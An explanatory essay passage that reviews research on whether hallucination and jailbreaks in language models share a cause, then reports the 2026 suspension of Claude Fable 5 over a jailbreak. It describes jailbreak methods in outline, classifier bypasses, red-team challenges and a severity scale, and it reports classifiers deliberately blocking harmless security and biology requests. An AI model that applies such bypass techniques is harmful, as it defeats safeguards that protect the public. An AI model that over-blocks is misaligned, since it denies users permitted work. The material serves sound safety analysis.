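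The first proposition is that the two losses approach the same value as the model's predictions concentrate on the target answer and its attention concentrates on the chosen position. The second is that the two gradients point in similar directions because they share a component, which describes how a shift of attention changes the model's output. A change to the input that brings a model closer to one failure should then tend to bring it closer to the other.

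However, the first proposition requires λ to approach zero, while the second requires it to be much larger than 1, so no single version of the hallucination loss satisfies both conditions.

The first proposition requires a tiny λ. Suppose the chosen position gets 90% of the attention and ten other positions get 1% each. If λ is 0.1, the hallucination loss is about 0.1 − 4.6 = −4.5, and it keeps falling as the other positions lose attention. The jailbreak loss can't go below zero, so the two losses can't converge in this case. Without the λ term, the two formulas have the same form, and each approaches zero when one option gets nearly all the weight. The same would be true of a loss whose target was a correct answer or a harmless recipe.

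Even with λ near zero, the stated assumptions don't guarantee the result. A model gives each possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Jin and colleagues assume that all the other tokens' scores shrink to zero relative to the target's. But a token with a score of zero still gets some probability, and this adds up over thousands of tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a target score of 10 and every other score at zero, the target would get only about 41%, and the jailbreak loss would be about 0.9 instead of zero. The proof in the paper's appendix does not solve this problem. It sets the difference between the two losses to zero and works out what relationship would make them equal, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

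The common component in the second proposition is real, but it isn't specific to these two failures. A transformer's answer depends on its attention, so the gradient of almost any score based on the answer will contain a similar component. Each loss also multiplies this component by different numbers, which help determine the gradient's direction.

### Fifty questions and eighty steps

The researchers tested the propositions on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two open models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters each. For each of 50 commonsense questions, they ran 80 steps of gradient-based search, once to lower the jailbreak loss and once to lower the hallucination loss. Both losses fell on both models.

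They also compared the gradients' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity stayed above 0.93 on both models. On MiniGPT-4 it was 0.934 when λ was 0.1 and 0.968 when λ was 100.

These similarities are high, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. But the second proposition predicts agreement only when λ is large, and the gradients agreed almost as well when λ was small, so something else may account for most of the similarity. Jin and colleagues did not include a comparison with an unrelated loss, such as one for producing a pancake recipe, which would have helped to find out. If the gradient for that loss also scored 0.93, the result would reflect how these models respond to any search of this kind.

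A more basic problem is that the hallucination loss doesn't measure whether the model's answer is false. A model that concentrates on "pool" might still answer correctly. The paper also presents both losses falling together as a sign that one process could reduce both vulnerabilities, but a falling jailbreak loss means the harmful answer is becoming more likely.

### Prompts built to cause hallucination

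The 50 questions came from *LLM Lies* (2023), in which Yao, Ning and colleagues had already linked hallucination to deliberate attacks. They chose a false statement and used gradients to alter a prompt until the model produced that statement. Some of the successful prompts were strings of random tokens that meant nothing to people. The researchers suggested that hallucinations might be a kind of adversarial example, an input altered to make a neural network go wrong.

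Their attack shows that someone doesn't have to dictate a particular falsehood in readable words, as Bakke did with the car dealer's chatbot, to make a model produce it. It is weaker evidence about why a chatbot would invent a refund rule when a customer asks an honest question, since nobody had searched for a wording that would mislead Air Canada's chatbot. A search that can make a model produce many different target texts will sometimes produce false ones and sometimes harmful ones, but this alone doesn't mean that false and harmful answers have the same cause when they occur without such a search.

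### Swapping the defences

Jin and colleagues got their most interesting evidence by testing whether defences against hallucination also work against jailbreaks, and vice versa. Two of their four methods were designed for hallucination. OPERA discourages a model from relying too heavily on a few earlier tokens, and VCD favours words that depend on what is in the picture. The other two, Goal Prioritization and AdaShield-Static, are prompts written to stop jailbreaks.

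The table shows the share of correct answers on HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading pictures, and the attack success rate of FigStep, a jailbreak that puts the request in a picture as text.

| Method | Designed for | LLaVA-1.5, right answers | MiniGPT-4, right answers | LLaVA-1.5, jailbreak success | MiniGPT-4, jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 19.6% | 15.2% | 82.2% | 74.8% |
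| OPERA | Hallucination | 42.8% | 41.2% | 34.8% | 27.4% |
| VCD | Hallucination | 35.6% | 33.2% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| Goal Prioritization | Jailbreaks | 32.4% | 30.4% | 36.4% | 28.6% |
| AdaShield-Static | Jailbreaks | 30.2% | 28.6% | 27.8% | 23.6% |

Every method helped with both hallucinations and jailbreaks. The two methods meant to reduce hallucinations even stopped more jailbreaks than Goal Prioritization did, both here and in tests of a second attack. This would be surprising if the two failures were unrelated.

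The same prompts could reduce both hallucinations and jailbreaks even if the two have different causes. The Goal Prioritization prompt includes an instruction to write down thoughts before answering, and AdaShield-Static includes one to examine the picture carefully. Either instruction could help with an optical illusion by making the model more careful in general.

The researchers also did not measure how often the defended models refused harmless requests. Blanket refusal can't explain the whole table, because a model that refused everything would get no right answers on HallusionBench. But a defence could make a model refuse harmless requests, such as reasonable questions about medicines, and still score very well in this experiment. Some of the jailbreaks may also have failed because the answers were too garbled to count as harmful.

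These experiments don't directly test the theory either. The researchers turned off picture input for the gradient tests, but the defence tests depended on pictures. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either part, or tried the same comparison on a leading model.

### The opposite result in text-only models

Five months later, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) followed up the idea in text-only models in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*. They also found a connection between the two failures, but in their experiments, making a model more truthful made it easier to misuse.

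They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They trained a small add-on to make it give wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This gave them a "hallucination direction" in the model's internal numbers, and they then pushed the model away from that direction with varying strength. They used a safety classifier to check whether its replies to the harmful requests in AdvBench and StrongREJECT were unsafe.

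| Strength of the push towards truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Two existing methods for making models more truthful also increased unsafe replies. The researchers traced this to some attention heads that contributed to both false answers and refusals, so weakening them reduced both. Unsafe replies also increased when the researchers suppressed the 20 heads where these roles overlapped most and strengthened others that did not support refusal.

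Mahmoud and colleagues' results support the claim that hallucination and refusal use some of the same parts of a model, but they are evidence against the idea that fixing one failure will fix the other. The two teams' results don't strictly contradict each other, because the teams used different models and methods, and a strong push can affect more than the behaviour it targets. The hallucination direction may also include something broader than falsehood. If moving away from it partly made the model more likely to answer directly, the model would also be more likely to answer harmful questions.

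Developers may be able to treat the two separately despite the overlap. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model on commonsense questions while blocking any change to the internal patterns they had identified with refusal. Its average accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 76.4% after standard training of the same type, and unsafe replies on AdvBench fell from 2.9% to 0.6%.

### Neurons that predict false answers

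The best evidence for a common cause comes from *H-Neurons* by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), who asked six open models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They then measured how much each neuron (one of the model's basic calculating units) contributed while the model wrote the answer itself. A simple statistical classifier picked out the neurons that best predicted a false answer.

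The chosen neurons, fewer than one in a thousand, identified false answers to new trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, depending on the model. Half of the answers tested were false. The same number of randomly selected neurons were 56% to 68% accurate.

The researchers next varied the activity of these neurons from zero to three times its normal level. Increasing it generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise in a question, to repeat false information from the prompt, and to abandon a right answer when the user expressed doubt. It also made the models more likely to comply with jailbreaks, which the researchers tested with Shen and colleagues' forbidden questions. Reducing the activity generally had the opposite effect, though the changes were not always steady.

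Gao and colleagues call the common factor "over-compliance". In their view, a model invents answers and gives in to jailbreaks because it tends to provide what the user asked for. This fits well with Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives. The neurons also predicted false answers in versions of the models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so later rewards for guessing probably didn't create the neurons.

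A retest suggests that the neurons are less special than they first seemed. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter version of the method to two small models from Google. As before, the neurons they found predicted false answers, very well on biomedical questions but only slightly better than chance on one set of general questions. But of the 22 neurons selected in one model across three sets of questions, 19 behaved much like neurons the method had not selected. Repeating the selection on resampled data often produced a different list.

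The effect of changing the neurons was also small. When Cavus and colleagues switched off nine of them, one model's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers left it at 48.2%. If the nine neurons simply caused false answers, accuracy should have gone up. Over-compliance could explain the fall, since a model that complies less would decline more questions, and the scoring rule counts refusals as wrong. But the researchers did not check whether the model had become worse at everything, which they call the most important gap to fill. They did not test jailbreaks either, so the evidence linking the neurons to jailbreaking still comes from Gao and colleagues' experiments.

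### Two failures inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers have traced individual examples of hallucinations and jailbreaks in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the two look quite different. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a simplified copy of the model whose parts, called features, are easier to interpret. Features often correspond to recognisable ideas, such as Texas or a request for something dangerous. The researchers followed how features affected one another, then checked the result by strengthening or weakening the same features in the real model.

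When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar to the model, and when asked which sport he plays, it replies that it can't find a record of him. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball" because "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" ones. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

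The same features were involved in a natural hallucination. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that other people had written. Its "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Karpathy's name was familiar to it, even though it lacked the correct answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

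In the jailbreak the researchers traced, the prompt disguised a dangerous word so that the model had to put it together from pieces. The model worked out each piece separately and wrote them in order, without first forming an internal representation of the whole word. The features for harmful requests therefore triggered a refusal only after the model had written the word and begun to answer. The model then broke off at the beginning of its next sentence.

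In both cases the model failed to refuse when it should have. The hallucination occurred because the model recognised Karpathy's name and wrongly treated that as knowledge of his papers, whereas the jailbreak worked because the model recognised the danger too late. Neither a better sense of which researchers wrote which papers nor earlier recognition of the disguised word would have prevented both failures.

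These are only a few examples, and other jailbreaks may work differently. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They often had to change features far more than ordinary use would, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism. The method also does not explain the model's attention, so if the two failures share a cause in the way attention shifts, as Jin and colleagues propose, it could easily miss it.

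### Traces of jailbreaks

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for signs of jailbreaks in the internal numbers of several open models. They found patterns that distinguished jailbreak prompts from harmless ones, and trained classifiers to estimate how strongly these patterns appeared in each layer of a model. (Each layer works on the output of the one before.) One of the models, Mamba, does not use attention. If jailbreaks produce similar patterns there, an explanation based entirely on attention is probably incomplete.

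The researchers then skipped the layers with the strongest traces in a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. Jin and colleagues' defence tests did not include this kind of check on harmless prompts.

Kadali and Papalexakis point out that a trace is not necessarily a cause. Jailbreak prompts also tend to differ from ordinary ones in length, subject and style, and a classifier may be detecting those differences. Relating this work to the shared-mechanism theory would require finding out whether the same layers matter when a model invents an answer to an honest question.

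### What a decisive test would look like

A decisive test would have to record separately whether each answer was false and whether it was harmful. Loose definitions can make the two failures look alike before anyone runs an experiment. If every bad output counts as a jailbreak, any apparent common cause comes partly from the wording. In the survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish jailbreaks from hallucinations by intent and trigger, but they also describe the jailbreak problem as producing "incorrect or inappropriate outputs" and call jailbreaking a "structural hallucination".

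Researchers could start with a large, recent model and use only honest questions to find the features or neurons that lead to false answers. They would repeat the search on different samples, as Cavus and colleagues did, to make sure that it kept finding much the same thing. Then they would weaken those parts and measure the effect on false answers, on jailbreaks and on harmless requests. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

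| Explanation | False answers | Successful jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause produces both failures | Fall | Fall | Little change |
| The change makes the model warier of everything | Fall | Fall | Rise |
| The failures have separate causes | Fall | Little change | Little change |
| The same parts support false answers and refusals | Fall | Rise | Little change or fall |

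The first two rows differ only in the last column, so an experiment that leaves out harmless requests can't distinguish them. The researchers would need to count "I don't know" separately from a refusal on safety grounds, because a model should decline to answer an impossible trivia question. They would also need to test general abilities, such as arithmetic, to check whether the change had simply damaged the model. Weakening the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much of the effect came from disturbing the model, regardless of which neurons were weakened.

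It would be equally useful to test whether the two failures have separate causes. They would, at least partly, if weakening the features for harmful requests let more jailbreaks through without affecting false answers, and adjusting the "known answer" features affected false answers but not jailbreaks. Lindsey and colleagues have identified both kinds of feature in one model, but they adjusted each kind only to explain the failure they had linked it to.

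A developer who changes a model to reduce hallucination has a practical reason to measure the jailbreak success rate before and after, because Jin and colleagues' results suggest the rate will fall, but Mahmoud and colleagues' suggest it could rise sharply.

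## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, a commercial chat model, because of a jailbreak, three days after its release. An attack success rate would have helped little with that decision, because it measures how often attacks work, not how much an attacker gains from a successful one. Most of the public details come from Anthropic, which made the model and had a strong interest in getting it back on sale.

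### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model, and than all but the most skilled people.

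Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

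The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic gave its first account on the evening of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it had seen identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities (weaknesses attackers could use). According to Anthropic, the government's letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence.

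Unlike the first statement, the account of 30 June said that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic played this down by pointing to its tests of other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

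Anthropic called all this routine defensive work. But in a later post, it listed exploit development among the things Fable 5's safeguards should block, so it seems they should have stopped the demonstration, even if it was no use to an attacker with access to other models.

The other parties gave less detail. Amazon's researchers had reported the bypass, but its cloud business, AWS, also sells access to Fable 5. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* welcomed the model's return to the company's Bedrock service. The government's view of the safeguards comes from Anthropic, which wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new versions and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

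According to an article that Willison quoted, Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, told a journalist that Anthropic had shown her the White House's report on the jailbreak but was not paying her.

### A different set of claims

Pliny the Liberator, who also posted the supposed system prompt, publicly claimed a jailbreak that week that was unrelated to the Amazon report. Pliny said he had used disguised characters and fictional stories, among other things, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article by a security specialist in the newsletter Resilient Cyber.

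Anthropic disputed that such posts showed a jailbreak. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that one researcher had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused in conversation, which is possible with nearly all language models. The spokesperson said that the strongest protections were in separate classifiers, which the researcher had not overcome, and that a true jailbreak would have to give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

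That definition is much narrower than the usual one, in which getting past a model's refusal is enough. Anthropic did not keep to it. On 30 June it defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and called the ones people had reported for Fable 5 "minor".

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic trains Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests, but also relies heavily on safety classifiers. A persona or flattering argument that gets the main model to comply may not affect a separate classifier.

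Cybersecurity is difficult for classifiers because so much of it is "dual use", meaning that attackers and defenders do the same things. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into a system to test it | Block, until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
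| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, studying logs | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests to leave what it calls a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a disguised attack is harder to pass off as innocent.

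Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. A lenient setting might block 90 of the harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, while a stricter setting might block 99 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones. The stricter setting stops nine more harmful requests, but it also turns away 4,000 more legitimate ones, and only about 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful. Harmless requests are so much more common that even a small error rate affects many people.

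Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any of its earlier models. When the classifiers block a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from the less capable Opus 4.8. When Resilient Cyber's writer asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks while researching the article on jailbreak scoring, a classifier blocked the request and Opus 4.8 answered instead.

Such switches occur in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to early figures reported by Tech Jack Solutions, which relied on other reports of Anthropic's announcement. That is an average, and a programmer who configures servers all day probably triggers the classifiers far more often than a novelist does.

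### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique the Amazon researchers had used. It reported that the classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction the model might still give information too vague to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber wrote that CAISI had verified the 99% figure, but in its own post Anthropic wrote only that CAISI had tested the safeguards and judged them strong.

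The figure applies to one known technique. As with OpenAI's fixes for DAN, somebody who looked for a variation might succeed far more often.

The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this but gave no figure, so outsiders can't weigh the benefit against the added false alarms. By the company's account, the benefit was small, because Anthropic had trained the classifier to block work that it considered harmless and that other models would do anyway.

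Classifiers have to answer quickly, but monitoring can take longer. Anthropic keeps records of Fable 5 conversations for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse, including jailbreaks that the classifiers missed. Some business customers dislike having their data kept. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that in September the company introduced a system for them that provides automated monitoring without retaining their data.

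### Constitutional Classifiers

The approach began with what Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, which a language model uses to generate training examples for the classifiers. By May 2025 Anthropic was using the classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives results from two tests of earlier versions. In the first, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak. None found one that worked on most of the questions and got answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's.

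The second was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Those four took about 50 hours on average, and none took less than about 33. Even after seven questions, the last one took at least three more hours, so people had to adapt successful techniques to each new question.

The answers also lost detail. Anthropic gave points for specific facts that a model without safeguards often included. Over the eight questions, the successful jailbreaks scored an average of 4.8, and the model without safeguards averaged 7.0. Much of the gap is probably due to people moving on to the next question as soon as they had enough points to pass, though it resembles the jailbreak tax that Nikolić and colleagues measured. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher.

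These numbers don't carry over directly to Fable 5. The classifiers that Anthropic later put into service were smaller than the ones in the challenge and had to block fewer harmless requests. Either change could make them easier to get past.

Anthropic has also published an attack success rate, which Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026) relayed in January. About one in twenty of the attacks that would have worked without the classifiers still got through. The article also reported that the classifiers raised costs, led to more refusals of harmless requests, and left two kinds of attack open.

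### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic distinguishes between minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but the request is within the safety margin and probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak gives an attacker only one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak can be used throughout a multi-step operation.

The difference matters most for long projects. In its 2025 report, Anthropic assumed that an amateur trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works on one question wouldn't help such a person much. This reasoning is weaker for cyberattacks, where a single working exploit for widely used software could do enormous damage.

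Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. Anthropic said none had found a universal jailbreak, and on 30 June it still knew of none, though it expected somebody would eventually find one. Fable 5 also withstood FAR.AI's tests that July, which gives some outside support to the company's confidence in the safeguards.

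### Should a narrow jailbreak take a model off the market?

Anthropic argued on 12 June that a government should not withdraw a model over a narrow jailbreak. It said every company's safeguards have such jailbreaks, so this standard would halt nearly all new releases. The same month, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. The proof supports Anthropic's premise, but it does not show how long a jailbreak takes to find, which a regulator would want to know.

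Many people who defend computer systems took Anthropic's side, and about 100 of them called for the government to reverse the order (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). They argued that the order took a tool away from defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its own model, GLM-5.2. According to a critique that Willison quoted on 16 June, the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, and nobody could remove the ability behind them without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

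The government's reasoning is harder to assess, because it shared so little of it with Anthropic. Resilient Cyber summarised the concern as being that jailbreaking could let the wrong people use a leading model's offensive abilities. There is a fair case for that concern. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, so only its safeguards keep the public from abilities that Anthropic considers too dangerous to release widely. Within three days of the launch, officials had evidence of a gap in those safeguards.

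Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was only a partial answer. It showed that the handful of vulnerabilities in the report were easy to find, but a technique that gets a model to look for easy flaws might also get it to look for hard ones. On 30 June, after more than two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic wrote that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, which is better evidence than anyone seems to have had on the evening of 12 June.

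This makes a short suspension for testing easier to defend than a withdrawal with no stated end. It does little to justify the form of the order. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, and because the company couldn't apply the rule to individual users, it became a ban on all of them. Anthropic might instead have sent every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 during the tests, but that would have meant relying on classifiers like those the Amazon researchers had just bypassed.

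Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It later promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they could run their own tests before a release. The government lifted the order after Anthropic had made the change to its safeguards, so the lifting doesn't show who was right.

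### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Companies that find a flaw in ordinary software can rate it from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version when Fable 5 returned.

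The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or speeds experts up a great deal |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
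| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person has kept it confidential | It is already public |

The first and third axes are easy to confuse because both involve expertise. Capability gain depends on whether the answers would help somebody who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak could require a very experienced prompter and still produce something that the best hackers couldn't.

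The scores on the four axes add up to a provisional level: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can't lower the provisional level, but they might raise it if no quick fix is possible or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other three scores would have been. Without this rule, harmless jailbreaks could rank highly. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an example involving SQL injection material of the kind found in common tutorials. A prompt that gets a model to repeat such a tutorial could score well on the other three axes by being public, easy to use and effective on many websites, but the attacker could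 have read the tutorial instead. Anthropic rates this example CJS-0. It gives CJS-4 to a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

### Where hallucination lowers the score

An attacker gains less from a jailbroken model that makes things up. Anthropic lowers a technique's score for capability gain if it produces many outputs, only some of them work, and it takes an expert to tell which. The attacker still has to supply the judgement the model was supposed to replace.

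Suppose a jailbroken model lists 100 vulnerabilities in a program, and an expert needs two hours to check each one. If five are real, the 200 hours of checking works out to 40 hours for each real vulnerability. If 50 are real, each takes four hours. Someone who could find a vulnerability unaided in 20 hours would lose time with the first list and save 16 hours per vulnerability with the second. A beginner might get nothing from either list, because a convincing description of a nonexistent flaw looks much like a description of a real one.

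Mei and colleagues' judge, BabyBLUE, would classify the false entries as failed jailbreaks. The CJS scale treats hallucination as only one of several factors that determine how much a working jailbreak is worth. Hallucination is also likely to matter less in hacking than in chemistry. An attacker can often run an exploit against a copy of the software and see at once whether it works, and a program can repeat the test thousands of times without an expert. Checking instructions for a chemical requires a laboratory and may injure whoever tries it.

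### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, software that many other programs used to keep logs. It let attackers run commands on other people's servers, and its disclosure in December 2021 set off a rush to repair them. Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the same jailbreak can score differently at different times.

If somebody had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If the technique had worked only on that one flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, but assessors could still have raised the final level, because an unknown critical flaw in widely used software is serious enough to justify a response by itself.

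If someone jailbroke a present-day model and got it to find Log4Shell, the model's answer could be identical to the one from 2021. But every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon researchers' finding would probably be rated CJS-0, because if every model Anthropic tested could produce the same results, Fable 5 added nothing. The scale would then have supported the company's position in June, provided that assessors scored only what the technique had produced. An official who suspected that the technique could uncover harder flaws would have wanted to score that possibility too, but the draft gives little guidance on estimating what a jailbreak might do beyond what its finder has tried.

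Another weakness of measuring against other models is that each capable model raises the baseline, so a jailbreak of the next one adds less. If several companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its model adds nothing to what the others already provide, even as the total danger grows. It also matters whether the other models must be jailbroken too before they answer.

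In a newer test that Anthropic ran on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. A jailbroken Opus could presumably find most of what a jailbroken Mythos could find in such a test. But the public can use Opus 5.5 only with its safeguards on, and the gain from jailbreaking Mythos looks much larger compared with that version.

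### Criticism of the scale

Resilient Cyber welcomed the draft but warned against repeating the history of CVSS. For years, US government agencies used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to fix software flaws, although the scores don't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker could reach the affected machine. The article cites research in which choosing fixes by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those rules with a method that considers such factors.

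The draft scale for jailbreaks has a similar gap. The same technique could get the same score whether it is used on the swimming pool's chatbot or on a model that can operate a company's servers, even though the second jailbreak could do far more damage. Organisations would have to adjust the scores themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most didn't with CVSS.

The article also questions who should run the scale. Companies that score jailbreaks of their own products have a reason to score them low, and a low score could now help keep a model on sale. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body and suggests OWASP, which is already developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The writer is a founding member of that project, as the article discloses, but so are people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US agencies.

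No agreed version of the CJS scale seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5, and the submissions should at least provide real cases to test the scale on.

### Fewer blocks, and vetted users

Anthropic has spent much of the time since July reducing the number of harmless requests it blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a change after which the biology classifier blocked many fewer harmless requests than at launch. In early testing of Fable 5.2, released in November, the classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's had. Pogorelec reports that blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If those two categories account for all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's must have been for cybersecurity.

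Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The fall in blocks isn't enough to confirm this by itself, because classifiers that missed more attacks would also block less. A convincing test would also measure the share of harmful requests that each version let through. Results for other current models are also hard to compare. For example, Gray Swan's rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon cover chemical weapons rather than hacking.

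Checking who is asking can also reduce mistaken blocks, since the text of a request can't prove a claim of permission like those in Talos's logs. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security professionals in October. Those who pass the vetting get Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocks, while the public versions still block most cybersecurity work. This moves part of the risk from the wording of a request to the vetting, so an attacker might now try to steal a verified user's account instead of writing a jailbreak.

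### Removing dangerous material from training

Classifiers and vetting work only while a company runs the model on its own computers. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without either, and can often remove its refusals with some further training. A developer could instead exclude material about cyberattacks from the model's training text.

If this worked perfectly, jailbreaking the model would be pointless, because it would have no dangerous knowledge to reveal. But a model that is good at programming could probably work out much of the missing material on its own.

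The method may work better for subjects that depend on obscure facts than for ones that depend on general skill. It could also change how a model fails. If a model has gaps in its knowledge, a jailbreak might produce a confident hallucination instead of real instructions.
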